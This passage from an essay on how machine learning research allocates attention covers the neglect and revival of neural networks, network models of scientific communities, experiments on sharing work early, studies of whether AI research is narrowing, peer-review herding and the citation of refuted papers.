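Complaints from that time are about too much enthusiasm for neural networks. The statistician Breiman (1995) warned that a field freezes when one tool becomes a "panacea (a.k.a. fad)", and he named networks trained with backpropagation as machine learning's current example. In one comparison, a network classified images of diseased and healthy bones with 95 percent accuracy, while a crude run of decision trees, a method Breiman had helped invent, reached 96 percent. So the second neglect began partly as a reasonable correction to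 a fad, supported by the kind of simple baseline that later critics would ask for.

Many researchers then turned to kernel methods, above all the support vector machine. It scores a new input *x* by comparing it with stored training examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

score(*x*) = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *a*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ) + *b*

Here *K* measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets *b* and the weights *a*. Training has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, while a deep network can end up with good or bad weights depending on its random starting point. That was a sound reason to prefer kernels. But the similarity measure is fixed in advance, and the machine learns only one layer of weights, much like the perceptrons of the 1960s.

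*The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from a 2012 course on neural networks, says that serious machine learning research had abandoned back propagation. Documents from the time suggest the neglect was less complete. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) compared methods for recognizing handwritten digits, and its team included both Yann LeCun, who had built the check reader's networks, and Vladimir Vapnik, an inventor of the support vector machine. The two knew each other's work, and both signed the abstract of a workshop talk that presented neural networks and support vector machines as members of one family.

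Neural networks also kept producing good results. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) reported that a simple network design could match the state of the art in reading documents. Their most important advice was to use as large a training set as possible. They also complained of a "confusing plethora" of neural network methods, which may have put some people off. Conferences didn't publish the papers they rejected, so it is hard to know how many researchers tried neural networks and were turned away. There is better evidence that neural networks stayed in use in a few areas while most people expected little from them elsewhere.

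### The 2012 contest

In the annual ImageNet competition, teams trained programs on the same large set of labeled photographs, and the organizers tested the programs on other photographs whose labels were kept secret. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3 percent, about 42 percent lower than the runner-up's 26.2 percent.

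In a contest, the advocates of each method tune it themselves, so nobody could blame the gap on a weak baseline. The gap also didn't depend on small differences between pictures, since models later ranked in nearly the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The network ran on graphics processors, which were cheap enough for many labs to buy, so skeptics could try the method themselves.

Neural networks had shown promise before AlexNet. In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft applying them to speech recognition, and matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. But AlexNet's ImageNet result was public and was on a task that a whole field worked on.

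In 1970, Block had asked readers to believe in the potential of deeper networks. By 2012, that potential had been measured in a contest, and open research is good at checking such results. The contest corrected the misjudgment of neural networks' promise, but only after a few groups had spent years on the unpopular direction. Its results came too late to help a student in 1998 decide whether to join them.

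### Were low expectations reasonable?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains such reversals differently. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that loses can look like a failure for decades.

Neural networks fit this account well. They need enormous numbers of multiplications, which can run in parallel, but ordinary processors of the time ran instructions one at a time. *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that making them work 20 years earlier would have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon. The naval official who had funded Rosenblatt thought a larger machine would have been pointless because the means to build it properly didn't exist. The 2012 lecture likewise says researchers had dropped backpropagation because computers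 were too slow and datasets too small.

If computing power per dollar doubled roughly every two years, a training run that took a week in 2012 would have taken about seven years on equally expensive equipment in 1995, and about 57,000 years in 1969. Anyone who predicted in 1969 that deep networks would soon recognize photographs would have been wrong, and a sponsor who wanted results within five years was right to fund other work.

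Slow hardware only partly excuses the neglect. Researchers in the 1960s also lacked a training rule, which required a new idea rather than faster computers, and fewer people looked for one after funding fell. Slow computers supported the judgment that neural networks wouldn't work on the machines of the time, but not the judgment that the subject was sterile. A field that believed only the first would have kept neural networks in its textbooks and returned to them every few years as computers improved.

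The hardware explanation also shows a limit of openness that the cascade model leaves out, because the model assumes that researchers' errors are independent. If a hundred groups test an idea on computers that are too slow for it, they all get the same discouraging result without copying one another. They can publish every failure honestly and still all be wrong about what the idea could do on better machines.

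Hooker's argument also applies to methods that succeed. Graphics processors happened to suit neural networks, so the 2012 result doesn't prove that neural networks were better than every rival method that suited the hardware less. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for Transformers, the networks behind most language models, could put alternatives such as text diffusion at a similar disadvantage.

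### Neglected ideas that stayed unproductive

Neural networks are a famous case of neglect because they eventually succeeded. Picking examples by their later success will always make the skeptics look wrong. Judging whether a typical sidelined idea deserved more work would require listing the directions researchers had sidelined by, say, 1995, and counting how many later succeeded.

Some ideas certainly disappointed. A 1996 AI textbook presented artificial life, the study of self-reproducing programs and other simulated biology, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic methods and neural networks. Artificial life had fascinated people in the early 1990s, when programs competing for computer time seemed to evolve like living populations. It then faded as a field, as cybernetics had decades earlier, although related work continues in biology. If it had produced the AI systems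 of the 2010s, we would now say that it had been neglected for too long.

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research while it was funding Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that a research program typically makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress within a few years. He had lost count of the researchers who said they needed just one more year and one more million dollars. Rosenblatt's request in 1969 would have sounded much like theirs.

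Funding a few people to work on an unpopular idea costs much less than backing it fully, and neural networks survived on roughly that kind of limited support. Small groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano kept developing them. Many members of these groups had trained in psychology, physics or engineering, and they worked largely outside the leading AI departments, among colleagues who had less reason to share the prevailing opinion of the method.

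## What models and experiments say about sharing ideas early

The cases so far can't show what openness itself causes, because nobody can rerun the history of neural networks or sparse autoencoders with the researchers working in secret. Theorists and experimenters have instead compared groups that see more or less of each other's work on the same problem.

### How a group can share everything and still be wrong

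In the cascade model, people go wrong because they see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows that scientists can also go wrong when they share all their evidence honestly. In its example, four medical researchers, A to D, can use an old treatment or a new one. Everyone knows how well the old treatment works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better.

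The new treatment is in fact better. The researchers put the probability of that at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, so only C and D try it. Each of their experiments has a 40 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, so there is a 16 percent chance that both do. An unfavorable result is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse, so each one multiplies a researcher's odds that it is better by two thirds. If both results are unfavorable, D's odds fall from 1.94 (66 to 34) to 0.86, a probability of 46 percent. She goes back to the old treatment, and so does C. Nobody is then using the new treatment, so no evidence will arrive to change their minds.

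D would have carried on if she hadn't known C's result. Suppose the four sit around a table, with C and D opposite each other, and each hears only from the people on either side.

| Researcher | Belief in the new treatment at the start | Treatment used | Belief after everyone hears both results | Belief if C and D don't hear from each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | old | 18% | 18% |
| B | 49% | old | 30% | 30% |
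| C | 51% | new | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | new | 46% | 56% |

With this seating, D still prefers the new treatment. Her next experiment has a 60 percent chance of supporting it, and three favorable results in a row would persuade B, who sits next to her, to try it too.

Zollman simulated groups of three to ten scientists who shared results in different ways, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which everyone saw every result settled on a method much faster. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbors' results, more often settled on the better method. He also tried every possible network of three to six scientists, and again found that groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but more reliably. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists changed methods in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group with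 few connections.

In Zollman's model, the only lasting mistake scientists can make is to drop a new method that is better than the old one. If the old method is better, they always end up using it, because anyone who tries the new one keeps producing evidence against it. Dropping a better new method resembles what happened to neural networks in the 1970s, when few people were producing new evidence about them. The model doesn't cover cases like the defenses against adversarial images, which researchers kept proposing although earlier ones had failed publicly.

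Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group can preserve a variety of methods either by limiting communication or by having scientists who start with beliefs so extreme that a few bad results don't change their minds. Alexander du Toit's stubborn work on continental drift preserved variety in the second way. But if a group has both limited communication and extreme beliefs, the variety lasts indefinitely and its members never agree.

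### How narrow the conditions are

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with different parameter values and found that the benefit of limited communication often disappears (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In the original simulations, the old method succeeds 50 percent of the time and the better one 50.1 percent. Each scientist tries her chosen method 1,000 times per round. The better method averages 501 successes, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 either way, so she gets fewer than 500 in about 46 percent of rounds.

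If the better method succeeds 52.5 percent of the time, a scientist testing it gets fewer than 500 successes in about 5 percent of rounds. With ten scientists, the ring and the fully connected group were equally reliable when the better method's success rate was 52.5 percent or higher. At 51 percent, their reliability differed by less than two percentage points.

The difference was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the ring settled on the better method every time and the fully connected group did so 99.12 percent of the time. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. A real field would rarely accept taking about 100 times as long to avoid an error that happens less than 1 percent of the time.

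Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few scientists, the experiments are small or the methods are nearly equal. They point out that it would be odd to advise scientists to share less data when data are scarce. Scientists can prevent the same mistake without the delay by continuing to investigate both methods. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring did better when they did this 5 percent of the time, but the fully connected group did better at 35 percent.

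It is unclear which of these conditions machine learning meets. The field has thousands of researchers, which should make the danger small. But an unpopular direction may have only a few groups working on it, and their early results may be a poor guide to what it could do ten years later. Rosenstock and colleagues write that we don't know which real communities resemble which models. Their results made them somewhat less worried that well-connected scientists go wrong in this way. In a handbook chapter, Zollman (2025) also calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

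### A programming contest with open and closed groups

The scientists in these models follow fixed rules. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested how early sharing affects people. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems, and 733 members signed up. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that compared and annotated 100,000 genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The site scored each program automatically.

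Boudreau and Lakhani divided the entrants at random into three groups with similar levels of skill. In the closed group, people could see each other's scores but not each other's programs until the contest ended. In the open group, everyone could read every program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group worked under the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

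| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group had 13 fewer participants than the closed group, which could be chance in groups of this size. But its participants also submitted only about three programs each, compared with seven in the closed group. They reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1, although only 60 percent of participants answered that question.

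The open group still produced by far the best program, because its members learned from each other. Of its 33 participants, 30 read other people's programs, about 34 each on average. Their scores tended to rise together, close to the best score so far, while scores in the closed group rose and fell without a common pattern. But sharing did not help the typical participant, since the median score was slightly lower in the open group.

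Three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used. An approach, in the table, is a particular combination of these techniques. The closed group tried more approaches, but it also had more participants. Both groups tried just under 0.6 approaches per participant, so lower participation alone could explain why the open group tried fewer. The distribution of programs across approaches is better evidence of convergence. The open group's programs were as concentrated as if they had been split equally among seven approaches, compared with ten for the closed group.

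The experiment had only one group of each kind, so one unusual participant could have affected a whole group's result. The prize rules also differed. All the money in the closed group went to the best programs, while half the money in the open group went to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used. Participants in the open group may have worked less because of these rules, rather than because others could copy their programs.

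Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting early sharing to produce better solutions in general. If a problem has many fairly good solutions that don't lead to better ones, they write, early sharing might lock people into one of them. In their contest, people could see from the scores which approach was ahead, so adopting it was fairly safe.

### Sharing every third round

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for the shortest route that visits 25 cities on a map and returns to the start. It is easy to tell which of two routes is shorter, but the problem has many dead ends, because a short route may be impossible to improve without changing several parts of it at once. The volunteers worked in groups of three and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds for each map. Some saw their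 partners' latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never.

| Partners' routes visible | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found the shortest route when the computer also saved each person's best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

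Groups that shared every round had good average routes but were less likely to find the best one. Groups that never shared often found the best one, but their average routes were worse. Groups that shared every third round did well on both. The experiment shows that occasional sharing beats constant sharing, but its lead over no sharing at finding the best route, 48.3 to 44.1 percent, isn't statistically significant.

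Surprisingly, in groups that shared every third round, the person with the best route improved most in the rounds when they could see their partners' routes, even though they had nothing better to copy. The partners had been working alone and had found correct pieces missing from the best route. Groups that shared constantly came close to the shortest route more often, with 22 or 23 of the 25 legs correct in 18.5 percent of rounds, compared with 10.6 percent for groups that shared every third round. But from that position they improved their route only 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the groups that shared less often.

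This advantage disappeared when the computer saved each person's best route and let them reload it by clicking a button. People then tried 20 to 29 percent fewer different routes, and all three kinds of group found the shortest one about equally often. Machine learning researchers often begin a project from the best public code, which saves them a lot of work but may discourage exploration in the same way.

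Constant sharing seems to have helped in the programming contest but hurt in this experiment. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the contest may have been more like their intermittent condition, which would make the two results more consistent than they appear. The researchers also wouldn't expect their result to hold for simple problems, which don't reward exploration, or for problems so irregular that part of someone else's solution is useless. In an earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, which Rosenstock and colleagues cite, less connected groups also seemed to do better on harder searches.

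### AI agents that choose what to read

These studies all give people or simulated scientists a single problem to solve, but researchers also have to decide which problems and papers deserve their attention. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, studied that decision with 1,000 AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which ones to read in full.

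The agents chose papers one after another in ten separate communities of 100. In five communities, they saw how many earlier agents had chosen each paper. In the other five, they saw nothing about earlier choices. Agents who saw the counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for the others. The five communities with counts covered 73 of the 114 papers between them, and the five without covered 90. In a typical community with counts, 80 percent of choices went to 13 papers, compared with 23 papers in a typical community without them.

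The papers ranked in almost the same order whether or not agents could see the counts. Visible counts mainly concentrated attention on papers that agents already liked, although communities that saw the counts also differed from each other somewhat more than communities that didn't.

Chupilkin then tested whether an arbitrary head start could change what agents chose. He picked 20 papers that had been moderately popular with the agents who saw no counts. In new communities of ten agents, he gave a random half of these papers five invented selections each before any agent chose. Agents chose a paper 60 percent of the time if it had the head start and 14 percent of the time if it didn't. The gap was as large among the last five agents as among the first five. Because half of the 20 papers had a head start in every community, some of the gap probably came from agents passing over the other half.

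These numbers are not reliable estimates for human scientists. The agents were all copies of one model, so they shared its preferences and all chose the same favorite paper. Human economists have different specialties and would probably start with more varied choices. The agents had also received every abstract, so they had little need of other agents' opinions. Human readers can't read everything, which gives them a better reason to rely on popularity and might make its influence stronger. The agents also spent no time reading the papers they chose.

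The effect probably has the same direction in people. Chupilkin adapted his design from an experiment on how people choose songs, and he cites studies of cultural markets and online platforms in which manipulated popularity changed what people chose. His results apply most directly to research systems in which many AI agents pass their selections to each other.

Such agents may narrow research even without popularity counts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents published papers from many fields, asked them for new ideas, and compared those ideas with human-written papers. The agents easily produced many coherent ideas that drew on earlier work, but these didn't substantially expand the range of what scientists explore.

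Single agents can also converge too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on open research questions. In trial runs, the agents often settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers made them explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. Limiting what they saw of each other's work would not have solved that problem.

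### What a closed group gains and loses

The studies of networks and intermittent sharing suggest that some isolation can preserve variety, but they don't make a strong case for secrecy. Zollman recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected, so that news of a success eventually reaches everyone. A private laboratory may be the opposite of his ring network. Its members talk to each other every day and hardly at all to outsiders, so they resemble a small, fully connected group, the kind in which simulated scientists most often dropped the better method. Several laboratories that work separately and publish later would be closer to what the model favors.

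A closed group also loses outside testing, which these models leave out. Zollman's scientists sometimes get misleading results by chance, but they never report false ones, so nobody has to check their work. Holman and Bruner added biased participants who try to sway the others, and Rosenstock and colleagues report that better-connected groups did better in this version. If a private group had invented thermometer encoding, an adversarial defense, its members might still believe in it, because they would never have faced the critics who broke it.

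Openness doesn't require early sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani call academic journals open even though scientists disclose their work there only when it is complete. Machine learning researchers who post preprints and code as they go are closer to the contest's open group. A field could therefore keep outside testing and still let groups develop their ideas separately for a while. Bernstein and colleagues' results support this, but the contest's results are mixed. The group that began sharing in the second week kept nearly as many participants and approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score, but its best program scored 83, compared with 100 for the open group's best.

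The value of a delay probably depends on how well researchers can judge an idea early. The contest and the route problem both had clear scores, and Zollman's scientists could count successes and failures. New research directions often lack such measures. A benchmark measures what a method can do now, and researchers couldn't tell from neural networks' scores in the 1990s what the method would do in 2012. Chupilkin's experiment comes closest to this situation because there was no correct list of papers to read, so we can't tell from it whether the agents that read more narrowly chose worse.

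## Where attention goes across the field, and whether refutations move it

Chupilkin's AI agents read a narrower set of papers when they could see what earlier agents had chosen. Human researchers also see what is popular, through citation counts, upvotes and conference programs. If popularity narrows their work in the same way, the effect should appear in what the field publishes. Several teams have looked for it, and their findings conflict.

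### Is AI research narrowing?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) feared that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was crowding out other methods before anyone fully knew its drawbacks. Two later papers also describe attention concentrating: *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) and *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Paper Espresso* that the field is "broadening, not converging". In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked whether topics grow smoothly or in jumps.

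| Study | Papers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, to August 2020 | three indexes of topic variety | variety rose after 2012, then stalled from 2017 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences, 1990–2021 | Gini coefficient over 150 topics | concentration fell until about 2012, then rose |
| Lu and colleagues | 7.2 million computer science papers, 1990–2025 | Gini coefficient over keywords | flat until 2017, then up from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years |
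| Du and colleagues | 13,388 papers upvoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, May 2023–April 2026 | entropy of topic labels | flat at around 7.9 bits |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | 80,814 papers accepted at five conferences, 2017–2025 | papers per topic per year | jumps for some topics, smooth growth for others |

The Gini coefficient, which Koch and colleagues applied to datasets, here rises as papers concentrate on fewer topics. Entropy is

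*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is one topic's share of the total. It rises as topics become more numerous or more equal. A value of 7.9 bits corresponds to about 240 equally common topics.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same papers. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers one year, ten on each of ten topics. Some years later it publishes 1,000, with 550 on one topic and ten on each of 45 others. The largest topic's share has grown from 10 to 55 percent and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.53, which looks like severe narrowing. But the number of topics has more than quadrupled, and entropy has risen slightly, from 3.32 to 3.46 bits.

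The risk of premature convergence may depend more on the number of people on the smaller topics than on their share of the field. In Kitcher's formula, a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, and in this example every smaller topic still gets ten papers. A rising Gini coefficient in a fast-growing field is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it seems.

The samples differ as much as the measures. Lu and colleagues sample papers from all of computer science, and AI's share of those papers rose from 40 to over 55 percent between 2017 and 2025. Some of the narrowing they found probably comes from AI growing faster than research on computer systems and theory, and that part is weak evidence about variety within AI.

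Du and colleagues start in May 2023, when interest in language models was already surging, so their flat line could mean that attention stayed as concentrated as it was then. A language model also made up their topic labels, and it can label one paper "VLMs" and another "Vision-Language Models". A monthly step merges such labels into about 20 groups, but 20 groups can't have an entropy above 4.3 bits. The 7.9 bits must therefore describe the finer labels, and duplicates among them exaggerate the variety.

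Klinger and colleagues disagree outright with Zhou and colleagues about the years from 2012 to 2017. Both teams used topic models, which group words that tend to occur together and treat each group as a topic. The difference may come from who was posting papers online. Of the AI papers Klinger's team found, 94 percent date from after 2012, so some of the growing variety could come from new groups starting to post. Klinger's team got similar results when it repeated its analysis with 1,000 papers from each year, which rules out an effect of the number of papers but not a change in who was posting.

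### Jumps, fads and noise

Khanbayov and Kurban found that fewer than 340 papers a year at the five conferences had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. These papers made up under 4 percent of accepted papers in 2022 and about 19 percent in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily over the whole period.

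A cascade would produce a jump like this, but so would strong evidence that reached everyone at once. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and any researcher could try it. Khanbayov and Kurban's counts fit both explanations.

They also tried to predict jumps from publication patterns, using four criteria fixed on data up to 2021. Of the topics that met the criteria, 27 percent jumped between 2023 and 2025, compared with 13.5 percent of all topics. These topics accounted for 63 percent of the jumps. The publication record therefore gives some warning of what will become popular, but most topics that met the criteria did not jump.

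Du and colleagues report a pattern that looks more like fads. Their median topic took eight months to reach its peak share of papers, then lost half of that share within one month. But much of the fall may be noise, because many of the topics are small. If a topic averages two papers a month and its popularity never changes, its best month in a year will probably have four or five papers by luck. The following month will have half as many or fewer about seven times in ten. A few topics declined more slowly, such as 3D reconstruction, which took six months to lose half its share.

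Du's team also sorted topics into phases of a hype cycle. It placed mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, on a stable plateau, the category for topics that fit no other phase. This is weak evidence that disappointment with sparse autoencoders did not drive readers away from the wider subject.

### What the counts can't settle

Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure. The narrowest organizations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, although the margins of error were wide. Individual organizations tended to broaden slightly between 2018 and 2020, while the field as a whole did not. The researchers point out that this could happen if the organizations were all moving onto the same topics.

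Lu and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion, that a bigger breakthrough captures attention more completely and so uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would have come from. They treat each noun that recurs in abstracts as an idea. New ideas surged after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, and each surge faded. The stock of ideas in use shrank more sharply at the end of the second cycle than at the end of the first. They concede that too few years have passed since 2022 for a firm claim about language models.

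The same team followed 3.7 million authors and recorded 918,862 moves between subfields, of which 54 percent ended in AI. The rest were moves out of AI or between systems and theory, so the figure doesn't show how far moves into AI outnumbered moves out, although AI gained more people than it lost every year. Established researchers in mid-career were the most likely to move. They had reputations to lose in the subfields they left, so their moves may carry more information than a student's choice of a popular subject.

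None of the five studies estimates how much work a topic deserved, so any narrowing could reflect good evidence instead of herding. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about what remains for the next change of direction. A count of nouns can't show whether the ideas that disappeared were any good.

### Do reviewers herd?

Reviewers help decide which topics appear in these counts, and they have more reason to follow colleagues' judgment when they are less confident in their own. In 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and workshops, Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025.

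*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first in a discussion. At ICML 2020, reviewers scored each paper alone, from 1 to 6. After the authors replied, the reviewers discussed the paper with each other and with an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the process.

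The team randomly split 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers into two groups. For 755 papers, it asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion and later asked the one with the lowest score to join. For the other 789, it reversed the order. Observing the discussions without assigning the order would have been misleading, because a reviewer who volunteers to speak first may also be the most forceful.

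Inviting both reviewers was important because inviting only one would have changed who took part as well as who spoke first. At an earlier conference, reviewers had posted a message in only 30 percent of cases. The team didn't tell reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

| | Most favorable reviewer asked to open | Least favorable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Most favorable reviewer did open | 53% | 9% |
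| Least favorable reviewer did open | 15% | 59% |
| Average first score from the reviewer who opened | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in that reviewer's score afterwards | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in the average score from all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The requests worked, since the reviewers who opened held very different opinions in the two groups. If the other reviewers had followed the opener, papers with a favorable opener would have been accepted more often. They were accepted slightly less often, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so a favorable opener is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by more than about a point.

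A short summary of the trial, *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, concludes that peer review needs no specific measures against herding. That conclusion is broader than the result supports, because the trial tested only the order of speaking, among people who had already written down their opinions and could read everyone else's reasons. A cascade is unlikely under those conditions.

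Reviewers did influence each other in another way. The spread of their scores fell by about a fifth in both groups. Closer agreement isn't always a sign of accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment on reviews of medical care in which discussion made paired reviewers agree more with each other but no more with other pairs.

The trial also couldn't detect opinions that reviewers share before they open a paper. If all of them expect a new method to beat the best published score, they will reject the same papers whoever speaks first.

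A simulation by Lu and colleagues shows another way reviewing could narrow a field. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. The team simulated 100 scientists, five of whom wrote far more papers than the rest, and had them score papers partly by taste. The stronger the rule, the faster accepted papers clustered around a few established tastes. The team chose the settings by hand and offers the model as an illustration of what could happen. They don't claim that it has happened at any conference.

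### Do researchers stop citing refuted work?

If refutations redirect effort, researchers should rely less on a paper after someone has refuted it. The longest record of whether they do comes from other sciences. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied papers in psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had repeated. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* puts the average gap at 16 citations a year. The gap didn't change after the failures became public, and only 12 percent of later citations acknowledged the failure.

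That comparison is between different papers, though, and a surprising claim may both attract more citations from the start and be less likely to be true. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, avoided this problem by comparing each paper with its own past. They collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and modeled how many citations each would otherwise have received as it aged. Failing to replicate was associated with an average drop from 24.1 to 20.8 citations a year, or 14 percent, and the drop grew over time.

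Clark and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes for the fall in citations, such as new methods or growing doubt about a whole line of work. In one of their alternative models, the immediate drop disappeared and only the gradual decline remained. If their estimate is right, a refuted paper keeps 86 percent of the citations it would otherwise have had. They note that some readers may find the correction too small and too slow.

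Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, challenges Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result. Their paper describes 80 cases, but the data they released contain 139, and even with their help he couldn't work out how they had selected the 80. Their statistical model also assumes that the variance of citation counts equals the mean, but in these data the mean is 438 and the variance is 504,639. Raff reran the analysis in six ways, and the papers that failed to replicate did not have significantly more citations in any of them. In some analyses the papers that replicated had more, and in others there was no difference, depending partly on which search engine had counted the citations.

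Raff then modeled citations year by year, treating each discipline separately, and found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine and machine learning, papers whose results another team had reproduced received more citations, as did machine learning papers with public code. Raff had picked many of the machine learning papers out of personal interest, so they may not represent the field. A separate study of biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*, found a similar pattern, with reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 receiving 3.4 more citations on average.

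This is reassuring about errors in results, but less so about how well the field judges which ideas are promising. A paper can be reproducible and still mislead, as the paper on the recommender system SpectralCF did because its data was badly split. Raff himself warns that shared code also preserves flaws in the method.

He also found that papers with more tables get more citations, and suggests that tables make reported results easy for later papers to reuse. The low figures for the contrastive loss in metric learning spread from paper to paper this way. A paper can gain citations because it is convenient to compare against, whether or not its numbers are fair.

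Neither Raff nor Clark's team tracked a machine learning paper's citations before and after a refutation. Clark's method would suit the broken defenses against adversarial images, because each attack paper provides a date from which to count. The totals would need careful interpretation, though, because they would include papers that cite a defense as a cautionary example as well as papers that cite it approvingly.

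### A conference track for refutations

The closest thing to such figures for machine learning is two anecdotes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. A critique of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticizes. Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results weren't reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet until two other researchers did so and published it.

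Schaeffer and colleagues blame weak incentives. Reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism and sometimes have ties to its authors. One researcher found that a new training method had outperformed another only because the other was badly tuned. He said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value one. Carlini had made a similar point about researchers who break their own defenses.

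Conferences also have few ways to correct papers they have accepted. Unlike journals, most can't attach a correction to a paper or make its authors withdraw it. ICLR lets anyone comment on submissions, but few people see the comments. Schaeffer and colleagues think stricter review before acceptance is unlikely to be enough. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier.

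One proposal is for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to each add a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own peer review, perhaps starting with a pilot. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, whether it concerns a central claim, whether it is constructive, and how much it changes what the field believes. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the published critique to the original paper. The track would be modeled on the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because researchers had too little reason to do that work.

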